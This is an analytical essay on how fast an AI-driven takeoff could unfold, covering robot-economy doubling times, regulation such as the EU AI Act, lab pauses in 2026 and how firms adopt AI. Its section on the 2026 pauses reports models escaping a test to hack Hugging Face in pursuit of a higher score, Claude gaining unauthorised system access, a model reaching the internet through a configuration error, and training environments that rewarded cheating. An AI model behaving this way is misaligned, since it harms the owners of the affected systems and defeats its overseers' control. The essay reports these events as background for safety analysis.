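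He uses these tables to find the mix of industries that lets the output of every product grow at the same rate, as fast as possible. With that mix, output doubles about once a year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included. Robots and chips cost so little compared with everything else that making them ten times as expensive barely changes the result. Such an economy would make mostly machinery, materials, energy and factories. If it used half its output for people's needs, it would double every 20 months.

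The calculation doesn't depend on new technology. As Erdil and Besiroglu argued, the economy grows faster because it can make its own workers, so extra factories are worth building. The American economy now consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment.

The doubling times apply only once the automated economy exists. Binder also modelled the transition to it, during which investors would compete for the same machine tools and construction workers, prices of physical goods would rise at first, and more people might work in factories than before. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

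Making 20 million humanoids a year within four years, starting from 50,000, would mean doubling production every five to six months, nearly nine times in a row. That is somewhat faster than production grew in 2026. Gears, motors and hands that last might limit production, but raw materials wouldn't, since 20 million robots of 60 kilograms each weigh about as much as 800,000 cars, less than 1% of the cars the world makes in a year.

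Binder doesn't think hardware is the obstacle. He points out that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, and that amputees have farmed and welded with simple hooks. AI could also use tools fixed directly to a robot arm, so it wouldn't need human-like hands. This is a good answer to the problem with Optimus's hands, but it doesn't address parts shortages in general. The industry averages in the tables also can't show whether one small supplier will delay everyone else.

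If robots could do all but one in twenty tasks, people could move to the remaining tasks from other work, and Binder thinks production could then grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. Raw material shortages matter less than one might expect, because mining is only about 1% of output. Cheap oil would run out first, and an economy that replaced fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double.

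A one-year doubling time is therefore plausible for a mature robot economy, but it is an upper estimate of the speed of growth, and growth in the first few years must be slower. If the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two and each later one takes a year, a tenfold increase takes a little over seven years and a thousandfold increase about 14.

### Which parts of takeoff have to wait

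Physical construction slows impact takeoff much more than capabilities takeoff. Office work doesn't have to wait for construction, but output of housing, energy and manufactured goods will probably take five to ten years to grow several times over, even if nobody objects and the robots work. That is much longer than Davidson's median takeoff of 1.7 years with a low training requirement, but much shorter than the decades earlier machines took to spread.

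Progress in AI's physical skills has to wait for robots to be built, because developers need robots to collect the data that trains robots. Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 Optimus robots practising tasks, according to 易, but it has to build them first.

The supply of chips and power can also slow capabilities takeoff. A chip plant ordered when 20%-AI arrives will take four or five years to open. Developers can probably reach 100%-AI on existing chips before then if the training requirement is low, but they may have to wait for the plant if it is high. Construction delays therefore slow takeoff most when the requirement is high. Since a low requirement also makes AI arrive earlier, these delays strengthen the link between early arrival and fast capability growth.

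A low training requirement speeds up the capabilities takeoff but has the opposite effect on the physical economy, because an earlier AI has fewer machines to work with. In Davidson's simulations, the low requirement brings 100%-AI in about 2034 instead of 2043. If the number of industrial robots keeps growing by 9% a year, there will be less than half as many in 2034 as in 2043. Catching up would take one extra doubling, or one to two years at the speeds Binder estimates. The low requirement shortens the median capabilities takeoff by 1.2 years, so the smaller starting stock could cancel that gain for physical production.

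## Regulation, liability and deliberate pauses

A hospital may own all the computers it needs to diagnose patients with AI, and the law may still require a doctor to sign every report. Delays like this come from people's decisions, so they can end quickly or last for decades. Which takeoff they slow depends largely on who makes the decision:

| Mechanism | Who decides | What has to wait | Delays so far | Takeoff it slows |
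|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on using AI in a sector | Regulators, licensing boards, courts, insurers | Use of AI in that sector | Often years | Impact |
| Rules on developing or releasing frontier models (the most capable of their day) | Legislatures and the agencies they appoint | Mostly paperwork, though some agencies can block sales | Little | Mainly impact |
| Decisions by developers to hold back | Company executives | Training runs, internal use, releases | 11 days to about four months | Both |

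### Radiology

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Radiology looked easy to automate because scans are digital and hospitals hold millions of old ones with known diagnoses. A year later, researchers at Stanford University reported that their program CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists.

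Demand for radiologists rose even though American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology by 2025. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that year that American training programmes had offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, and that average pay had reached $520,000, 48% more than in 2015.

Part of the explanation is technical. Most of these products look for one or a few conditions, whereas a radiologist has to notice anything wrong. A program trained on one hospital's scans also often does worse on another's. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears each product for a stated use, which is usually to assist a doctor, and a company that wants its program to work alone has to provide stronger evidence. For mammograms, stronger evidence wouldn't be enough, because federal law requires a qualified doctor to interpret every one.

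Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep the doctor. If a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient can sue and the radiologist's insurer pays. Mousa found malpractice policies that cover only readings a licensed doctor has reviewed, so a hospital that let AI work alone might have to pay damages itself. But liability could eventually encourage doctors to use AI, since a court might find them negligent for ignoring a tool that most of their colleagues use.

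Payment rules also affect adoption. American insurers pay for a doctor's interpretation but rarely pay extra for AI, so a hospital has to recover the cost of the AI from the time it saves. When insurers do pay extra, even a poor tool can spread. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying for an early generation of breast-cancer detection software in the early 2000s. Most American clinics adopted it, although large studies found that it did not improve accuracy.

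Regulation may not be the only reason radiologists kept their jobs. A study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. By Amdahl's law, instant reading would let them do about 1.6 times as much work (1/0.64), and doctors tend to order more scans when they can get them faster. The work can also change a lot while a doctor stays in charge. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, AI was used to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. This cut the reading workload by 44%, and the screening detected 29% more cancers.

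Radiology is therefore good evidence that licences and insurance can keep a person in the process for a decade after AI matches doctors on a narrow test. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do the whole job, because no such AI existed during that decade. In either case, the rules limit only how hospitals use the programs, and developers can keep improving them.

### Resistance from people with something to lose

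Workers and firms that AI threatens have reason to defend such rules and to ask for new ones. Davidson expected this resistance, and some groups have already succeeded. In October 2024, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days, partly over automation, and won a contract that rules out fully automated terminals until 2030. In August 2025, Illinois banned AI from providing therapy, with the support of the state's social workers, though licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling and notes.

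The people who resist AI tend to have a union, a licence or a friendly legislature. A marketing assistant usually has none of these, and a new firm that uses AI from the start has no staff to object. Resistance will therefore probably slow some sectors a lot and others hardly at all. A fast takeoff might also provoke more resistance, since politicians would find it harder to ignore millions of job losses in one year than the same losses spread over twenty.

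### Laws on frontier models

The EU AI Act, the broadest AI law, covers both models and their uses. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them. If a model took more than 1e25 FLOP to train, the developer must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model from the European market.

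The Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as choosing whom to hire or lend to, were also due to start in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have to meet safety rules. The Act exempts research and testing done before a product goes on sale.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act has similar aims and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois, besides its therapy ban, has required employers since January 2026 to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

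These duties take up some of developers' staff time and may delay a release by a few weeks, but they don't stop anyone from training a more capable model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, and finds that most risk management is still voluntary. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" that helps explain why legislators are cautious. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

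In November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed federal legislation that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and before using a model internally, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A regulator could also ban the release of a model it found too dangerous. Such a law could slow capabilities takeoff directly, but as of December 2026 it was only a proposal.

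### The pauses of 2026

Developers' own decisions slowed training more than any law did. Anthropic's first interruption of the year involved its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks it uses to train models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company was adding environments faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating, which can teach a model to cheat elsewhere. In April the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month, and found problems in more than 10% of them. Around the same time, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features.

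In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, along with four other services, according to Fortune (2026). The models were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI also had early signs that Astra, a model it was still developing, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability under OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August.

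The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to check its own tests, and it found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and reinforcement learning in the riskier environments. By the end of August, it had restarted the tests and most of the training.

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that teams of AI agents then tried to escape OpenAI's restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

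| Company and time | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Had work resumed by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments | Changes to those environments | About a month | Yes |
| OpenAI, summer | Attack on Hugging Face, Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Yes |
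| Anthropic, August | Claude's access to real systems during tests | Some cybersecurity tests, riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Mostly |
| OpenAI, September | A model's access to the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Yes |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pre-training of the next model | At least six weeks | No, planned for January |

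The last pause in the table is the only one not caused by an accident. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's account that Anthropic acted in advance to address safety and security concerns. *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (UNN, 2026) adds that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

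Anthropic has also held back finished models. It kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and in November was still withholding some newer models until its filters against misuse improved. Holding back a model delays customers' access, but it slows development less if the company can keep using the model for its own research.

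All the pauses were partial. OpenAI's smaller training runs and evaluations continued in August, and the company said in September that it had not halted all research. UA.News reports that Anthropic's smaller research projects also continued in November, and that Amodei expected this to make up for some of the lost time. Outsiders can't easily check how long the pauses lasted. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November start date, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in October. That disclosure is some evidence that the delay was real, because false statements to investors carry legal risk.

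Even so, the pauses are direct evidence that safety failures can slow development after strong capabilities exist. The summer pause happened because the models were good at hacking, so it came when it could lengthen capabilities takeoff. Such pauses may matter more if AI arrives early, since researchers will have had less time to learn how to control it. However, the delays were small. Six weeks is about 7% of the 1.7-year median takeoff in Davidson's low-requirement simulations.

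Some burdens continue after training resumes. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models. Even if this increase applied to all of the company's compute, growth of half an order of magnitude a year, the average in Davidson's estimate, would offset it in about two months.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using that model for research meant to make later models more capable. This rule could matter more than any of Anthropic's pauses. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

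The effect of a fixed wait depends on how fast progress is. Suppose a developer needs 90 days to produce each new generation of models. A 14-day wait then makes each cycle about 16% longer. If AI later cuts the work to 14 days, the same wait doubles the cycle, and a 90-day wait makes it about seven times as long. These figures are upper limits, because the previous model can keep working during the wait. A rule that barely slows development in 2026 could therefore slow it seriously just when AI begins to do most of the research, which is when progress accelerates most in Davidson's model.

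The rule would have to withstand commercial pressure until then. It exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Tech Trenches compares the rule to a written instruction that nothing enforces. A wait required by law would be harder to avoid, especially if independent inspectors worked inside the laboratories, as Amodei also proposes.

### The economic case for going slowly

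Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study whether a government should slow a useful technology while its harms are uncertain. They conclude that the best path of adoption is gradual and usually starts slowly before speeding up. In their model, waiting lets society learn about the risks. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, adoption should be slower when progress is faster.

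A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a technology brings a gain of 1 in its first year and g in its second. There is a 5% chance that it is harmful, in which case anyone who adopted it in the first year can't undo the decision and suffers damage worth 15g. People who wait a year learn whether it is harmful and adopt it only if it is safe.

Expected gain from adopting at once = 1 + g − 0.05 × 15g = 1 + 0.25g

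Expected gain from waiting = 0.95g

If the technology doesn't improve (g = 1), adopting at once is worth 1.25 and waiting 0.95. If it doubles in value (g = 2), the figures are 1.5 and 1.9, so waiting is better. Faster improvement makes the second year worth more, while waiting still gives up only the first year's gain. The result depends on damage being both large and hard to reverse, which is more plausible for a power grid than for a tool that drafts advertisements.

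Firms may adopt the technology too quickly because other people bear part of the damage. According to Quartz, an earlier version of the paper proposed a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors. The government would thus allow the technology first where mistakes do little harm, much as it regulates hospitals more strictly than advertising agencies today.

Some dangers appear only when a technology is used on a large scale, so waiting can't reveal them all. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both by waiting and by scaling up. In the model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can't reverse that choice. The firm may know more than the regulator, and it takes more risk than society would like because it gets a larger share of the gains or bears less of the harm.

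The regulator in the model works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information. It then makes that path a maximum. The firm can go slower without penalty but can't exceed the limit, and the regulator moves the limit as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the risk-taking preferences they allow. The main idea of the proof is that a risk-loving firm goes slower than the limit only if it has a reason, such as private information that waiting is valuable, and society benefits from that caution too.

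They also show that the adaptive limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator would never want to abandon halfway. Firms therefore have less reason to gamble on a change of policy. The argument still holds when waiting also gives time to make the technology safer.

Both papers describe what a well-informed government should do, not what governments are likely to do. *Technology Speed Limits* gives no number for the right speed, and it models a single firm whose scale the regulator can observe. The case for a speed limit is weaker if a competitor abroad can ignore it.

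### Why delays may stay short

Competition is the most obvious obstacle to a long pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but could lose customers and researchers if it slows down alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. But *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

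How long one country can delay depends on its lead. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, the United States could delay for perhaps a year before losing its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China. A delay of 6 to 12 months could still lengthen a 1.7-year takeoff by about 30% to 60%, but only if the leading American companies agree to slow down together.

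Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, rather than one-off decisions. The American government has mostly pushed in the opposite direction. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were growing a year later, as the balance of power in Washington was about to shift. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A federal law that overrode state laws could remove some of the few duties developers already have.

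Companies can also move to avoid regulation. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars, and Uber took them to Arizona within days. Moving doesn't help a company that wants to sell in the stricter place, so a large market such as the EU keeps some influence. But a model released late in Europe can still change the economy elsewhere, and its developer can use it to build the next model.

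Existing rules slow AI most in medicine and other regulated work, and least in AI research, where a delay would do the most to lengthen capabilities takeoff. A hospital needs approval before it lets AI diagnose a patient, but a developer in California can let its newest model design training experiments without approval, as long as it reports on the risks.

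## How firms reorganise around AI

Firms can use AI for most office work without the kind of regulatory approval a hospital needs for AI diagnosis. A building supplies wholesaler could let AI write its price quotes tomorrow, but it might still take years to gain much from it.

Suppose the wholesaler's clerks write quotes for builders. Buying access to a capable model takes an afternoon, but the clerks find that it can write a polite email in seconds and doesn't know the prices. The firm has to connect it to the stock list, the delivery schedule and each customer's discount. These may sit in three programs that don't share data, and only the sales manager knows some of the discounts. Once the AI can write a complete quote, the quote still waits a day for the manager's signature, so customers notice no difference until the firm changes its approval rules. If the manager stops reading every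 quote, someone else has to check a sample, and the firm has to decide who is responsible when the AI sells timber below cost. The firm's accounts improve only after these changes, when it employs fewer clerks, moves them to other work or sells something new, such as instant quotes at night.

A better model helps most with the early steps, since the later ones depend on the firm's records, habits and lines of responsibility. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) studied businesses that had built Anthropic's models into their own software. These firms handed over a task for the AI to complete in 77% of cases, compared with about half on Anthropic's chat website. Price made little difference to which tasks they chose. For complex work, though, the AI needed a lot of information about the firm, and Appel and colleagues suggest that some companies would have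 to spend a lot modernising their data to supply it. They inferred this from how early adopters used AI, so the problem may be worse at firms that haven't started using it.

Checking can be slow too, because a tool that works for its developer may fail for its customers. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a program from the health-software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), many AI projects stall because companies add a tool to an existing routine and leave its users to work out when to trust it.

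### Four speeds of change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, built a general forecast on such delays in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, but to take decades to transform the economy. They distinguish the methods that researchers invent from the applications that companies build with them. They also divide adoption into a stage when individuals learn to use the applications and a later one when organisations and laws change. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk he gave at a World Bank conference, listed what slows each stage:

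| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Applications | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the last details of making a product work |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning time, safety |
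| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The forecast doesn't assume that AI will stop improving. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They think the main obstacles lie outside the AI, so an AI that improved its own design wouldn't remove them. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved knows its drawbacks. They also doubt that faster work always creates more value. If the lawyers on both sides of a dispute use AI to write twice as many documents, neither client is better off.

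Much of their evidence concerns how little people use the AI available to them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. This raised labour productivity by perhaps 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the time people spent using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose one on any given day.

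The last example partly undermines the argument. OpenAI made ChatGPT select a reasoning model automatically, and use of these models rose sharply. People had been slow to adopt them mainly because they had to find them in a menu, and a single product release removed that obstacle. Other obstacles may be just as easy to remove, but nobody can tell in advance which ones are. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

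### Electric motors and the J-curve

The electric motor is the classic case of a delayed benefit. The economic historian Paul David compared it with the computer in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*. A nineteenth-century factory had one large steam engine that turned long shafts along the ceilings, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep the shafts short, and put those that needed the most power closest to the engine. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big motor and kept the shafts and belts. They gained little, because power was a small part of their costs.

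The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Factories could then spread over one floor, with the machines in the order the work required, and workers could stop one machine without stopping the others. But this layout required a new building, and the old ones still worked. American cities had power stations from the early 1880s, yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory machinery's power. Their share passed half around 1920. Over the next decade, manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the decade before, and David could link roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of small motors.

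*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why such a delay also distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each bring in one unit of sales a year. For two years, ten of them leave their normal work to clean up the firm's records and redesign jobs. Sales fall to 90 a year, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten are producing something valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count better organisation as output. In the third year the ten return to their normal work, and sales rise to 115. Measured productivity has dipped and then climbed above its starting point, like a letter J. The firm gave up 20 units of sales and now gains 15 a year, so it breaks even three years and four months after it began.

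Computer hardware and software came with a large investment in organisation and skills that official productivity figures left out. Counting that investment, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than the official figures implied.

The J-curve is a convenient theory for anyone selling AI, because it lets them present missing productivity gains as a sign that gains will come later. A technology that never raised productivity would look the same in the first few years. The economist Paul Krugman also warns against relying too heavily on the example of electrification. He thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight: the long boom after the Second World War, which didn't depend on radical new technology, and the productivity boom from information technology, which faded disappointingly early.

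### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses, from a sample of about 1.2 million, whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In October 2025 about 10% said they had used it to produce goods or services. The next month the bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts use at 17% to 20% from December to early May. Most of that jump came from the wording. Under the old question, use rose by 2.3 percentage points in the year to October 2024 and by 4 points in the year after, so growth was speeding up from a low level.

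Just over 21% of firms were using AI by the second quarter of 2026, according to a TechInformed report on a government comparison of firms' plans with their later use. Six months earlier, slightly more than 20% had expected to be using it by then. Firms were too optimistic in 2023, so they seem to have become better at predicting their own use.

Large firms are more likely than small ones to use AI. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which plots the Census figures for August 2026, shows about a fifth of the smallest employers using AI and more than a third of the largest. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the end of 2025 employed 32% of workers.

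Other surveys give much higher numbers. For a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, economists surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports that 69% of the firms, and 78% of the American ones, used some form of AI. Part of the difference comes from the question, since a firm can have an AI tool without having used it in the past two weeks. The choice of firms also matters, because most American businesses are tiny and the Census Bureau's headline figure gives them the same weight as large ones.

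Workers have also taken up AI ahead of their employers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18% of firms using AI with the 41% of individuals who said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. At small businesses, 19% of workers told the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation that employees trying out tools had driven adoption, while 11% credited their managers. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports that about one in ten had been offered formal training.

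All these figures fall steeply when occasional use is excluded. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), Yu, Fleming and colleagues measured how deeply America's largest listed companies had adopted AI, using the annual reports these companies must file with regulators. They had a language model score each firm from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI at the core of its operations and finances), and checked the results by hand. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had taken the bank's training programme.

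| Source | Who was in the sample | Any use | Deeper use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBER survey, from @IT | Executives in four countries | 69% of firms | At most 11% saw an effect on productivity |
| Yu and colleagues | S&P 500 firms, 2025 | 82% were at least exploring AI | 11% had integrated it deeply |
| Goldman Sachs survey, from The Tribune | Owners from its programme, August 2026 | 86% | 15% had fully integrated it |
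| US Chamber survey, from MH&L | Workers at small businesses | 50% | 3% automated workflows with little human involvement |

The measures of depth differ, and none is very good. In the study by Yu and colleagues, a company that sells AI can score 5 simply because AI dominates its annual report, and technology firms made up two-thirds of the deep adopters. On their figures, only about 4% of the other firms had integrated AI deeply. The business owners in the Goldman Sachs sample had chosen to take a business course, so they are probably keener than most. Still, The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) fits the general picture, reporting that 86% of the owners who used AI relied on ordinary chatbots, 18% used agents that carry out tasks, and 12% had custom-built tools.

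### A curve through two points

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped, or logistic, curve. Adoption grows slowly at first, fastest when half the market has the technology, and then slowly again. On this curve, the odds of use (the share of firms that use the technology divided by the share that don't) grow by the same factor each year.

Suppose use rises from 18% to 22% in eight months, roughly the pace in the Census data for 2026. The odds go from 0.18/0.82, or 0.220, to 0.22/0.78, or 0.282, so they grow by a factor of 1.285. At 80% use the odds are 4, about 14 times higher than at 22%. Then

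time needed = 8 months × ln(4 ÷ 0.282) ÷ ln(1.285) ≈ 85 months

or about seven more years.

The answer is very sensitive to the second number. If use had reached 21% instead of 22%, the same calculation would give more than nine years, and at 23% it would give less than six. The Census figures rose over 2026, but they ranged from 17% to 20% between December and early May, so slightly different start and end dates could change the answer by years. The curve also assumes that nearly every firm will eventually adopt AI. Kent Beck, in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, points out that successful and failed innovations look identical early on.

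AI adoption doesn't always rise smoothly. *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, an *Economist* article in *Mint*, described an apparent stall in late 2025. In one survey, the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. Growth resumed in 2026, so a forecast that extended the autumn trend would have been wrong within months.

An answer of seven years would be the time until 80% of firms use AI for something. In Goldman Sachs's sample, AI use rose from 56% to 86% in two years, but only about one user in six had fully integrated it by the end. A firm counts as a user if it only summarises meetings with a chatbot, but firms that have rebuilt a whole department around AI, such as claims, matter far more for the economy.

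### What firms have gained so far

In the NBER survey, 89% of executives saw no effect of AI on productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain in sales per employee was 0.29%. They expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years, or 2.3% in the United States, though 60% still expected none. The US figure is about three-quarters of a percentage point a year, which economists would welcome but is far short of a takeoff. These executives may not be good judges of what is coming, since they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week and 28% never used it.

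Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern in annual reports. The profit margins of S&P 500 firms follow a J-curve as adoption deepens, and the deepest adopters have higher margins than firms that don't use AI. But deep adopters earned no more revenue per employee. Yu and colleagues claim only a correlation, which may arise because profitable firms have more money to spend on AI.

Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, gathered accounts from executives in November. One had inherited a $10 million AI bill and couldn't find out what the company had got for it. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant, said that at almost every company, some workers report getting more done but the company as a whole sees no result. A recruiter said some firms were replacing 20% to 30% of their senior managers because those managers couldn't make the change.

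AI has changed programming more than any other work, but faster coding may not speed up the whole firm. In three field experiments, Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues gave an early AI assistant that suggested code to randomly chosen developers from a group of nearly 5,000. Those who had it completed about 26% more tasks. But Elliott told Peck that faster coding hasn't made firms any quicker at deciding what to do with the code. Review can also limit output. If a team writes 20 changes a week and can review 25, using AI to double the writing to 40 raises output by only a quarter, and the backlog grows by 15 changes a week. To release all 40, the team would have to change how it reviews code.

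Outside programming, workers often keep the time that AI saves. Among small-business workers who told the US Chamber how they used that time, 59% did more or better work, but 28% avoided overtime and 23% took breaks or dealt with personal matters. The last two uses benefit workers but don't appear in sales.

The survey evidence is equally consistent with the start of a J-curve and with AI that wasn't yet good enough for most jobs. The surveys mainly cover 2023 to 2025, when firms had much weaker systems, so they are better evidence of how slowly firms reorganise than of what AI will eventually be worth.

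### Millions of users and growing revenue

People who expect faster adoption point to how quickly AI has reached the public. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. In the United States, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that use at home or at work was 62% in May 2026. According to Appel and colleagues, the personal computer took about 20 years to reach most American homes, and electricity reached farms over 30 years after it reached cities.

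Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a chatbot's popularity is weak evidence about the hard part of adoption, which is changing how people work. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million, because the people who were curious about it had already signed up. That slowdown didn't last, since Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million people using leading AI systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor still think instant access has probably made diffusion only "slightly faster", because people need as long as ever to change their habits at work.

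Firms seem likely to take considerably less time to adopt AI and reorganise around it than the forty years they took with electricity. A good part of those forty years went on building power stations, waiting for power to get cheaper and waiting for steam-driven factories to wear out. A firm that wants to use AI already has computers and an internet connection, and it doesn't have to demolish anything. The history of the electric motor is therefore a better guide to how long a firm takes to reorganise once it has started than to the total delay.

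Revenue is stronger evidence than a count of users, because firms don't usually keep paying for something they never use. In late 2025 the AI industry earned about $50 billion a year, according to the article in Mint, and revenue has risen steeply since. The article also cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that AI companies would need about $650 billion a year to justify their investment up to 2030. Even that would be less than 1% of world output. Revenue can understate AI's value, because competition keeps prices down, or overstate it, as in the case of the executive with the $10 million bill. It shows that firms are getting through the access and trial stages quickly, but not how many have redesigned the work.

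### AI as a remote employee

Earlier technologies required firms to rearrange jobs around a machine, but Second Thoughts suggests that AI might adapt to the job instead. It would join the wholesaler like a new remote employee, with an email account and a list of people to ask. It would read old quotes, notice discounts that nobody had written down, and call the sales manager about them. The firm could keep its three programs and its approval rules.

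Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the idea that AI could help firms work out how to use AI, a job skilled workers have always done. This would considerably shorten the slowest steps of reorganising. New employees need weeks or months to become useful, but if one copy of an AI learns how a firm works, the firm can have a hundred copies that know it.

AI that replaces a salary saves a firm money even if the firm changes nothing else, because wages are usually the largest cost of office work. Factory owners who put a big electric motor where the steam engine had been saved less, because power was a small part of their costs. The wholesaler would later gain more by redesigning the work, but it wouldn't have to wait for that to save money.

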